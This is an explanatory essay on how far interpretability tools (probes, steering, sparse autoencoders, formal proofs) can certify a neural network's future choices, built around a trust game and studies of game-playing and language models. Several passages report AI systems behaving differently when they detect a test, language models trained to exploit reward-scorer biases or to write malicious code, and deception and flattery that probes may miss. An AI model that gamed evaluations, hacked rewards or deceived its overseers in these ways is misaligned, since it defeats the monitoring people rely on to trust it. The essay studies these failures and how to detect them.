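# How Far Inspecting a Neural Network's Internals Can Certify Its Future Choices

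## What a certificate of future choices would have to show

Inspecting a neural network's internals means examining the computation behind an artificial agent's choices, as well as its outward behaviour, to predict what it will do. Much of the interest comes from developers who want to find faults before they deploy a system. Inspection also bears on the older problem of making a promise or threat believable. People rely on contracts, reputation or the fear of punishment to do this. An agent that runs on a neural network could in principle let others examine the mechanism that makes its decisions and check how it will decide, which no person can do.

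The agent's policy, here implemented by a trained neural network, is the rule that turns a situation into a choice. The committer is the agent, or its designer, who wants others to believe a promise or threat about the agent's future choices. An inspector examines the network, and a certificate is evidence from that inspection that supports a stated claim about the policy's choices in a stated set of situations. Most of the inspection tools come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the parts of a network produce its behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), sets a demanding standard for understanding a network: knowledge of its mechanisms should let someone predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal with it. To certify future choices, an inspector needs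 knowledge that allows prediction.

### The trust game

Economists study the problem with a simple game. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, designed a version that rules out reputation, contracts and punishment. Two strangers each start with $10. The first may send any part of it to the second, the experimenters triple that sum, and the second decides how much to send back. If both care only about their own money, the second keeps everything and the first, expecting this, sends nothing. But 30 of the 32 first movers sent something, according to EconPort's summary of the experiment, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, and those who sent the full $10 got back $10.20 on average. Returns varied widely, and of the 28 second movers whose partner had sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing.

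Researchers have since made an AI system the second mover. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to an AI, knowing only that its decision process was unknown and that it aimed to maximise its own points. An inspector's job is to provide evidence about that process.

Suppose, then, that an investor has 10 and may entrust it to an agent that runs on a neural network. The 10 becomes 30 in the agent's hands, and the agent's designer promises that the network will return 15. If the network keeps the promise, the investor gains 5. If it returns nothing, the investor loses 10. Write p for the probability that the network keeps the promise. An investor who is neither averse to risk nor fond of it should invest when

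5p − 10(1 − p) ≥ 0, that is, when p ≥ 10/15 = 2/3.

With a possible loss L and a possible gain g, the same step gives p ≥ L/(L + g). In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist Coleman expressed the rule in terms of odds, with trust placed when p/(1 − p) exceeds L/g. He treated trust as a bet, and information as a way for the person placing it to move their estimate of p well away from the point of indifference. In one of his cases, a London merchant bank committed £200,000 within minutes, based on a telephone call from a Norwegian shipowner. If the favour had been worth £2,000 in later business, the bank would have needed a p of about 0.99.

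The threshold rises when the loss grows proportionally more than the gain, for instance because the network also gets access to the rest of the investor's savings. Larger sums alone do not raise it. If the investor entrusts 1,000 and the network promises to return 1,500, the threshold is still 2/3.

| Loss if the network breaks the promise | Gain if it keeps it | Required p | Highest tolerable failure rate |
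|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.667 | 1 in 3 |
| 95 | 5 | 0.95 | 1 in 20 |
| 495 | 5 | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| 49,995 | 5 | 0.9999 | 1 in 10,000 |

Inspection also has a price. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which Alice can entrust $100,000 of savings to a company's AI assistant. She gains $25,000 if the company deals honestly and loses everything if it cheats, so she needs the chance of honest dealing to be at least 80%. Without inspection, the company very probably cheats in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own), and Alice keeps her money out. If she can pay $7,000 to run the AI's code in a sandbox and learn what it will do, there is a new equilibrium in which the company cheats 7% of the time, Alice checks in five cases out of six, and both gain. The 7% is the cost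 of the check divided by the loss it can prevent, so cheaper inspection means less cheating. The model assumes that the AI either doesn't learn that it is being simulated or can't react to that. Other work lets each side read the other's source code before acting. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes equilibria between the designers of such agents, known as program equilibria.

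A commitment may also have to hold over many games, because the same network can play thousands of them. If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and failures are independent, the chance that the network keeps 10,000 promises in a row is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. This hardly matters to an investor who risks 10 to gain 5 each time, since one breach in 10,000 games still leaves a total gain of 49,985, but it matters a great deal if one breach would be ruinous. A 99% chance of 10,000 kept promises requires a failure rate of about one in a million.

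### Weights and activations

A neural network is a long calculation built from simple units. A typical unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and, in many designs, replaces a negative total with zero. Training sets the weights and constants (usually both called "weights"), which then stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe the calculation as a chain in which the input is the activation at layer zero, each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, and the last layer's activations are the output.

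A toy trustee shows the difference. Let x be the sum the network receives, three times what the investor entrusted, and let the promise be to return half of x. The network has three units:

- Unit A has activation x.
- Unit B has activation x − 300, or zero if that is negative.
- Unit C has activation x, like A.

The output is 0.5 times A, minus 5 times B, plus 0 times C, or zero if that total is negative. When the investor entrusts 10, x is 30, the activations of A, B and C are 30, 0 and 30, and the network returns 15. When the investor entrusts 200, x is 600, B has activation 300, and the network returns nothing. The network returns the promised amount for every investment up to 100, less than that for investments between 100 and about 111, and nothing for larger ones.

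Anyone can find the broken promise here by reading a handful of numbers. A trained network's weights determine its computation just as completely, but reading them doesn't reveal the rule it follows. The units have no labels, and Sharkey and colleagues report that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Even a small network can do a simple task by an unfamiliar method. Researchers trained one to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and only later worked out that it used Fourier transforms, a technique for breaking signals into waves.

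Small details of the weights can matter as much as their broad pattern. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) describes small networks whose weights a language model wrote directly from a description of the task, with no training. One network, with 19,207 weights, was meant to give the day of the week for any date. The language model had set one constant to 4 instead of 5, so every answer was off by a day. A network's output also depends on the arithmetic the computer uses. A network that computes distances through a maze is exact in 32-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic it goes wrong from 684 steps onwards. A certificate therefore has to state which arithmetic it covers.

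### Why watching the network is not enough

An alternative to reading a network's weights is to run it many times and count the failures. This works well when the stakes are modest. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − r) to the power n, which falls to 5% after roughly 3/r tests. This is the rule of three, which medical researchers use for side effects that a trial has not observed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a trial with no adverse events does not show that the treatment causes none.

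The investor who needs p ≥ 2/3 can bound the failure rate below 1 in 3 with 95% confidence after eight tests without a failure. Bounding it below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such tests, and bounding it below 1 in a million takes about three million. A single failure increases the number of tests needed.

A bigger difficulty than the amount of testing required is that the bound holds only for the distribution from which the tester drew the inputs. Three million tests of the toy trustee with investments of up to 100 would find no failures, and the resulting bound would be correct for such investments. It would not cover an investment of 200, which is off distribution, meaning unlike anything in the tests. Such a gap can arise without any intent to deceive, because training shapes a network only on the inputs it includes. If there is intent, the assumption in Alice's game becomes important,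 because a network that responds differently to signs of a test makes the tested distribution a poor guide to the real one.

### Four claims an inspector might make

Inspecting the network's internals might do better, but a claim that inspection shows the network will keep its promise can mean four different things. It can mean that some component correlates with the choice, that the component causes the choice, that the policy rarely fails on a stated distribution, or that the policy never fails on a stated set of inputs. The later sections assess each inspection method against these four claims.

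Correlation is usually the easiest to establish. The inspector records activations over many games and trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property from them, such as whether the network will return the promised sum. A good score means that the information is present at that point in the network, but not that the network uses it. Unit C in the toy trustee perfectly predicts the sum returned for every investment up to 100, yet its weight in the output is zero, so deleting it would change nothing. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about refusals by language models. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, an inspector may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that this layer computes it, because an earlier layer might produce both the activations and the refusal.

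To claim causation, the inspector has to intervene in the computation. Ablation removes or replaces part of it, and steering changes activations, to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. If the inspector sets unit A to zero, the toy trustee returns nothing, so A does cause the repayments. But this test doesn't reveal the danger from unit B. Ablating B has no effect on any investment up to 100, so an inspector who experiments only in that range will conclude that B does nothing. According to Joshi and colleagues, evidence from interventions supports a claim about the tested conditions but does not show that the inspector has found the only mechanism or that the effect carries over to new inputs. Even within the tested range, an explanation can be wrong about individual cases. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that a circuit, a subset of components that supposedly carries out a task,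 can match the network's average performance on a dataset while matching individual examples poorly.

Unlike either of those claims, an average-case guarantee gives the investor a value for p. It bounds how often the policy fails when inputs come from a stated distribution. If the bound is r, the investor can use 1 − r as p in the threshold. Repeated tests can supply such a bound, and perhaps mechanistic estimates can too, by deducing the average from the network's weights and structure. The guarantee suits many small games better than one large one, because it permits failures and does not specify where they occur. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) adds that statistical guarantees can miss rare events and are hard to combine with the methods engineers use to verify ordinary software.

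A worst-case guarantee is the claim that the policy fails on no input in a stated set. If the proof is sound, p is 1 inside that set. Such proofs already exist for small networks of a convenient form. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 12 of their 15 written networks as exact on every input of a stated domain. One of them checks the validity of 16-digit card numbers, and they covered all 10^16 digit strings in a tenth of a second by tracking the 145 distinct states that the calculation can reach. The weights in these networks are mostly small whole numbers or short fractions, so proofs about them are much easier than proofs about trained networks. Sharkey and colleagues judged that formal verification of any nontrivial property of large, general AI systems was well beyond what mechanistic interpretability could support at the start of 2025.

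For trained networks of moderate size, a proof may limit how badly a network can fail rather than show that it never fails. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow (2025)* compares proven limits with test results for networks that help to run electricity grids. The proven limits on how badly a network could violate the grid's constraints, over the whole range of inputs, were larger than the worst violations in the test sets. Part of the gap may be real violations that the tests missed, and part may be overestimation, because the proof has to err on the side of caution. An investor who demands a worst-case guarantee may therefore reject a network that would have performed as promised.

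A claim about the weights, however strong, does not cover the prompts and tools around the network. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) lists the question of when guarantees on components extend to the complete system as an open research problem.

The stated set also matters as much as the word "never". The certified networks give wrong answers without warning outside their domains. The one that finds shortest paths, for example, reports 4,096 for every distance above 4,096. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore pair many of their certificates with an easy check by the user, who in this case flags any answer of exactly 4,096. Similarly, "This network returns half of any sum it receives, up to 300" is a true worst-case claim about the toy trustee, and an investor who never entrusts more than 100 can rely on it, whatever unit B does above 300.

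## Finding a goal or an intention inside a policy with probes and steering

When a network has millions of weights, unlike the toy trustee, an inspector usually starts by looking in its activations for a pattern that accompanies a particular goal, plan or choice. The standard tool is the linear probe, and steering is the usual check on what a probe has found. Researchers have tried both on language models and on game-playing networks, where later moves show whether a reading was right.

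### How to build a probe

Suppose an inspector wants to know, before a trustee network pays out, whether it will return the promised sum. The inspector runs the network through several thousand games, records the activations at one layer just before each payment, and labels each game 1 if the network kept the promise and 0 if it broke it. Write h for the list of activations in one game. The probe has a coefficient for each activation, together written w, and a constant b. It converts the activations into a probability:

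P(kept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w·h means multiplying each activation by its coefficient and adding up the results. A standard fitting method, logistic regression, adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as well as they can. With two activations, w = (2, −1) and b = −1, a game with activations 1.5 and 0.5 scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. The coefficients also define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score rises as the activations move along it.

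The inspector then chooses a threshold below which a probability counts as a warning. A threshold of 0.5 will miss some breaches and cause some false alarms. Raising it to 0.9 catches more breaches but also causes more false alarms.

A probe can still score well on new games when the network hasn't computed the answer, because the probe may compute it from other information in the layer. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe small and by training a second probe on something that cannot contain the network's learned computation, such as the raw input or the activations of an untrained network. If the original probe scores much higher than the second, the network probably computed the answer.

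### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, with no built-in model of what its moves would do. They trained a probe to predict, for every square, whether and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it (up, down, left, right or never). They labeled the squares after each game ended, because the labels depend on the rest of the game. The probe received only the square's 32 activations, so with five possible labels it had 160 coefficients. Trained on 3,000 games and tested on 1,000 others, it did far better than a probe that received the board itself. When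 they drew its predictions as arrows on the grid, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing.

So far this is only correlation, like the match between unit C and the toy trustee's repayments. To find out whether the network uses the information, the researchers steered it. They took the coefficients for one answer, w_k, and added them to a square's activations:

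h′ = h + w_k.

If the network uses this direction as the probe does, it should now act as if k were the answer for that square. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk by a short route, which it normally takes, or a long one. They added the direction for "never" to squares on the short route and the matching direction to the first square of the long one. When they steered the last of the network's three layers, the agent took the long route 98.8% of the time, against 27.8% when they added random directions of similar size. Rerouting a box worked less well, succeeding 80.6% of the time in the last layer and 56.2% in the first.

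Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, did similar work at the same time on difficult levels from a standard collection. They used a more exact edit:

h′ = h + w · max(0, α − w·h) / ‖w‖².

This is the smallest change that lifts the score w·h to a chosen value α, and it does nothing if the score is already that high. They then counted how often the agent's action changed to match. The table's predictive score is an F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that were correct with the share of true cases it found. The best-case column counts an edit as a success if it worked for any of the alternative directions without creating an obvious dead end.

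| What the probe predicts | Predictive score (%) | Steering success, average (%) | Steering success, best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The next-box probe predicted well, but steering with it changed the agent's action only about one time in twenty, so high predictive scores don't show that the agent relies on what a probe finds. A weak steering result doesn't prove that the network ignores the information either. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square of the box, target or agent, and the activations for other squares still encoded the old plan. Strong edits could also make the agent act at random.

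The box probe predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But when steering gave the agent a worse plan and then stopped, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. The plan in its activations therefore predicted what it would do if nothing changed its course, so an investor also needs to know what could change it.

In the later study *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of such a network without using probes. A channel is a grid of activations with one value for each square. They found 59 channels that stored the planned routes. Erasing what these had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels also reduced it, by 10.5%, and the researchers could not name a pattern in 21 of those. Edits to the channels for box movement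 changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases. Edits to the channels for its own movement did so in 53.2%, partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Edits to channels that hold only the next action were the most reliable, at 99.7%.

### Two goals that agree during training

A plan covers only one level of a game, so an inspector who wants to predict an agent's choices in new situations would like to find the goal behind its plans. But training can leave open which goal that is. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally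 ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent outside its training distribution keeps its skills but pursues something other than the reward its designers intended.

Let R be the intended reward, for reaching the coin, and R′ a rival, for reaching the right-hand end. If R and R′ assign the same value to every possible course of play in the training levels, every policy earns the same score under both, and the training score can't favour one over the other. Watching the agent in those levels doesn't help. By Bayes' rule,

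P(R | play) / P(R′ | play) = [P(play | R) / P(play | R′)] × [P(R) / P(R′)].

If agents with either goal would play in the same way, the likelihood ratio equals 1, and observing their play doesn't change the odds. The toy trustee's rule is ambiguous in the same way, because "return half" and "return half of any sum up to 300" produce the same repayment for every investment up to 100.

The rival goal can also be a color or an object rather than a place. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. They also trained an agent on a game that rewards only opening chests, each of which uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining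 chests.

More varied training reduces the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and describes an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level and then coped with coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if the two goals require different behaviour in it. In its version of the keys game, most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests are distinguishing, and most with 3 keys and 10 chests are approximately non-distinguishing.

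An inspector, like a designer, needs inputs on which rival goals would lead to different behavior. A probe for "heading for the coin" trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end may equally be a probe for "heading right", and testing it on similar levels won't settle which it is. Where in the system the inspector looks also matters. Langosco and colleagues found that two components of the CoinRun agent, one that chose moves and one that predicted future reward, had learned different rival goals.

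### A maze network with an editable goal

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) inspected one of these networks in detail. It had learned to reach cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay within the top-right 5×5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner. The researchers first tried to predict which it would do from the layout alone, using about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split at some square. Three distances, including the one from that square to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

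The researchers then found 11 channels, out of 128 about halfway through the network, that were active where the cheese was. To test these channels, they replaced their activations with ones from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred move at the parting square changed in 40% of cases. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11% of cases, so the channels also affect the move in ways unrelated to the cheese's position.

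The researchers could also redirect the network by manually setting one activation, out of 32,768 at that layer, to a high value. This often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. They measured control by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct path to a target, which adjusts for distance. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, the average over all targets was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures make the method look a little more reliable than it is. At a constant 0.647 per step, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a detour only 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 only 2.6%, although it could still arrive after a wrong turn.

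Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has cheese-seeking mechanisms they did not find. It was harder to steer the agent to targets far from the route to the top-right corner. Subtracting the activations that the cheese produces made the agent less likely to seek it, but adding them had no effect on cheese-seeking. The researchers could also strengthen the agent's tendency to go to the corner, but not weaken it.

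The channels represent where the cheese is, but finding them doesn't establish whether the agent will pursue it. This is the largest gap for someone trying to predict where the agent will go. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with the cheese far from the corner, the agent ignored the cheese's new position, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. An inspector who found the 11 channels and concluded that the network seeks cheese would have identified a real mechanism but mispredicted the agent's behavior in many mazes.

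### A chess move the network found and did not play

Chess is a harder test, because the network is larger and its developers built it to win rather than for research. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network, which has 109 million weights, considers future moves without that search. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

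The researchers counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply. A probe predicted the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. To test for causation, the researchers altered the position slightly to change the best move, then copied one square's activations from the altered position into the original. Copying the activations of the third move's destination square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size would take a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the squares with no special role averaged 0.55.

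So the network's look-ahead influences its choice, at least in difficult puzzles that it gets right. Jenner and colleagues had removed the puzzles it gets wrong, since they had no reason to expect its activations to contain the best line of play there. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied those failures in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They ran each intermediate layer's activations through the network's output stage, a technique called the logit lens, to see which move the network would play if its computation ended there. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer had the winning move but the final output did not. They called these forgotten puzzles. After filtering much as the earlier study had, they had 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones, so 27% of the total were forgotten.

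The network also looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. Probes could still decode the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, and blocking the relevant information still made the correct move less likely. The network's separate output for estimating the chance of winning rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the chosen move in 97% of cases. But the final layers favoured safe play. Most of the winning moves began a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead.

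To test this explanation, the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the steering did more than recover answers already present in the layers. Sandmann and colleagues ran these causal tests on a single network and do not explain exactly how its preference for safety works.

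These results matter for certificates because an inspector could read the winning line correctly with a probe, confirm with causal tests that the line affects the output, and still be wrong to predict that the network will play it. The cause seems to be a gap in what training covered. When the researchers applied the training procedure to the forgotten puzzles, its target put 93.1% of the weight on the correct move, so training would have taught the network to play these moves if such positions had come up. They probably never did, and cautious play that suits ordinary games carried over to positions where it loses. With enough search, the complete engine often finds the correct move.

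### Reading language models

In a game, an inspector can label an example by waiting to see what happens, but labels for a language model's intentions are harder to get. A deception probe needs examples of both deceptive and honest answers, and the easiest way to produce deceptive ones is to tell the model to lie. The probe may then respond to the instruction and miss a model that deceives without being told to.

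Error rates also need care. If a share r of answers is deceptive, and a probe catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of honest answers, then the chance that an unflagged answer is deceptive is

r(1 − d) / [r(1 − d) + (1 − r)(1 − f)].

If a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and flags 1% of honest ones, and 100 answers in 10,000 are deceptive, it will flag 95 deceptive answers and 99 honest ones, so about half of its flags will be wrong. Of the 9,806 answers it doesn't flag, 5 will be deceptive, or about 1 in 2,000. That would satisfy an investor who can tolerate a failure rate of 1 in 100 but not one who needs 1 in 10,000. If the detection rate dropped to 50% on an unfamiliar kind of input, about 1 in 200 unflagged answers would be deceptive, and the probe's output would not show the drop.

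Overrides like the chess network's also occur in language models. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which false examples in the prompt caused late layers to replace a correct answer present in intermediate layers, and a 2026 study in which a tendency towards flattery had the same effect.

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a way to read activations without choosing a question or labelling examples first. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations h at one position t in a text would alter the final layer's activations at that position and every later one. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

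J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t.

The Jacobian lens multiplies a layer's activations by J_ℓ and passes the result through the model's normal output stage. This gives a ranked list of the words that such activations tend to make the model produce, now or later, across many contexts. The logit lens, by contrast, assumes that every layer represents information in the same way as the final layer, and its output for early layers is often unreadable.

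When the researchers asked Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the readings included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, the readings included words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" even when the model's text gave no sign of them. In some tests they also included "fake" and "fictional", which the researchers interpret as recognition that the situation was an evaluation. Ablating those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

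This is direct evidence for the worry about Alice's sandbox, that a network may respond to signs of a test. It's weaker evidence about how the model would behave in a real situation, because ablation can put a network into states it never reaches by itself. Taufeeque and colleagues chose a gentler form of ablation in their later Sokoban study for this reason. Harmful behaviour after ablation shows that the network can behave that way, but not how often it would in a real situation.

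The researchers also examined two models trained to misbehave. In a model trained to exploit the biases of the systems that score answers during training, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In a model prone to writing malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". The results are encouraging, although the researchers already knew what was wrong with each model.

Finding no suspicious words is much less informative. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, is named after a neuroscience theory in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available to many processes at once. The summary compares this part to the thoughts a person can describe and control, as opposed to the activity that adjusts their posture. According to the full paper, most of a model's representations lie outside the workspace. A model can still write fluently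 and make many automatic inferences when the workspace is suppressed, though it struggles with more complex reasoning. The lens, which the paper calls an imperfect tool, covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

Training can also change the readings. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in conversations without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its readings. Removing the new representations largely undid the improvement, so the readings and the behaviour changed together in this case, but a committer who wanted to mislead would try to change the readings without changing the behaviour.

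### Warning of a choice in progress

Of the four claims an inspector might make, the probes support correlation and the steering supports causation. To turn a probe into an average-case guarantee, and so give the investor a value for p, someone has to measure how often it misses a breach on a stated distribution. By the rule of three, the probe would have to catch about 300 independent breaches without a miss to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%. A network that rarely breaks its promises produces few breaches, and those a researcher provokes may not resemble the ones that matter. None of these experiments was designed to provide a worst-case guarantee, and the forgotten puzzles show that a network does not always act on a plan that an inspector can read in it.

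Even a better probe would be limited to the inputs an inspector tries, because activations exist only while a network processes a particular input. Before the investor hands over any money, the inspector can invent games and read the activations they produce, but cannot read the activations for a game that nobody thought of.

Once the real game has begun, a probe can read the trustee's activations. Suppose a third party holds the 30 until the probe has done so, and returns the investor's 10 if the probe gives a warning. The investor is then relying on the network and the probe together. The probe still has to work on whatever input arrives, but nobody has to predict the network's choice before the situation comes up.

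## Sparse dictionary features and why they differ from one training run to the next

A probe can only test for a concept that the inspector has already thought of. An inspector who doesn't know what to look for would want a list of every concept the policy uses, to check for any that could lead to a broken promise. Researchers often try to produce such lists with sparse autoencoders. Many entries look convincing on their own, but two runs of the same procedure on the same network can produce quite different lists.

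### More concepts than neurons

The simplest list would have one entry for each neuron, or unit, in the network, but many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space instead of a neuron. The directions have to overlap, but this does little harm if only a few concepts are present at once.

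Suppose that one layer of a trustee network has two neurons and represents three concepts: "a promise is in force", "the sum is large" and "the investor is new". The network can give them three directions, 120 degrees apart:

- promise: a₁ = (1, 0)
- large sum: a₂ = (−0.5, 0.866)
- new investor: a₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

The first neuron's activation rises when a promise is in force and falls when either of the other two concepts is present. An inspector who studied only that neuron would struggle to label it, although each of the three directions has a clear meaning.

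### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller model that tries to recover such directions from recorded activations. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a direction in activation space. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the general form. An encoder turns the activations h into a list z of feature strengths, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ of the activations:

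z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the feature directions. The function σ sets most strengths to zero and leaves none negative. In a ReLU SAE it replaces negative values with zero, and in a TopK SAE it keeps only the k largest values. Training adjusts the weights and constants to reduce the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α L_reg(z),

where the first term measures the error in the reconstruction and the second, if the design includes it, penalises the use of many features. A common penalty, called L1, is the sum of the strengths in z.

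For example, suppose the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder are a₁, a₂ and a₃, the constants are zero, and α is 0.1. If a promise is in force at strength 2 and nothing else is present, h is (2, 0). The encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns these into z = (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns (2, 0), which equals h, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

If the sum is also large, at strength 1, then h is 2a₁ + a₂ = (1.5, 0.866). The encoder computes 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so z is (1.5, 0, 0) and the decoder returns (1.5, 0). The squared error is 0.75 and the loss is 0.9. The "large sum" feature is zero although the sum is large, and a large sum is what leads the toy trustee to break its promise. A different encoder could separate this pair of concepts, but no encoder of this form recovers all three pairs correctly. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, which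 leaves room for directions that interfere much less.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Templeton and others at Anthropic soon trained SAEs on a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and a separate group did so on GPT-4. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, write that many researchers hoped SAEs would give them a full list of a model's features, which might let them check a safety property such as that the model "will never lie". That would be a worst-case claim, so a single missing feature could undermine it.

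One sign of missing features is the loss of information in ĥ. To measure this loss, researchers replace h with ĥ and run the rest of the network. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model usually made its predictions only as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate is rough because it relies on extrapolated trends. Bushnaq also pointed out that an SAE could miss half or more of a model's features and still raise the prediction error only slightly.

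### Two runs, two dictionaries

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If a network had one true list of features and SAEs could find it, the seed wouldn't matter. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed.

Since the entries of a dictionary come in no particular order, the researchers first had to pair them up. They measured the similarity of two directions u and v by the cosine of the angle between them,

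cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then found the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this once for the encoders and once for the decoders. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. That is an angle of about 46 degrees or less, so even a shared feature can differ a good deal from its partner.

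SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, had dictionaries of about 32,000 features and shared 42% of them across runs. SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, a model about 50 times larger, had dictionaries of about 131,000 features and shared 30%. ReLU SAEs with the L1 penalty shared more features across runs than TopK SAEs did, even when both used the same number of features at a time. Earlier studies of ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, an older language model, had found over 90% of features shared, though with smaller dictionaries.

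The features without a partner were not just noise. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 on a test of how well a label picks out the texts that activate a feature, while the dictionary's average was 0.72. Its nearest counterpart in the other run responded to single characters inside longer words. An inspector who had only the other run's dictionary would find no feature for those citations and no sign that one was missing.

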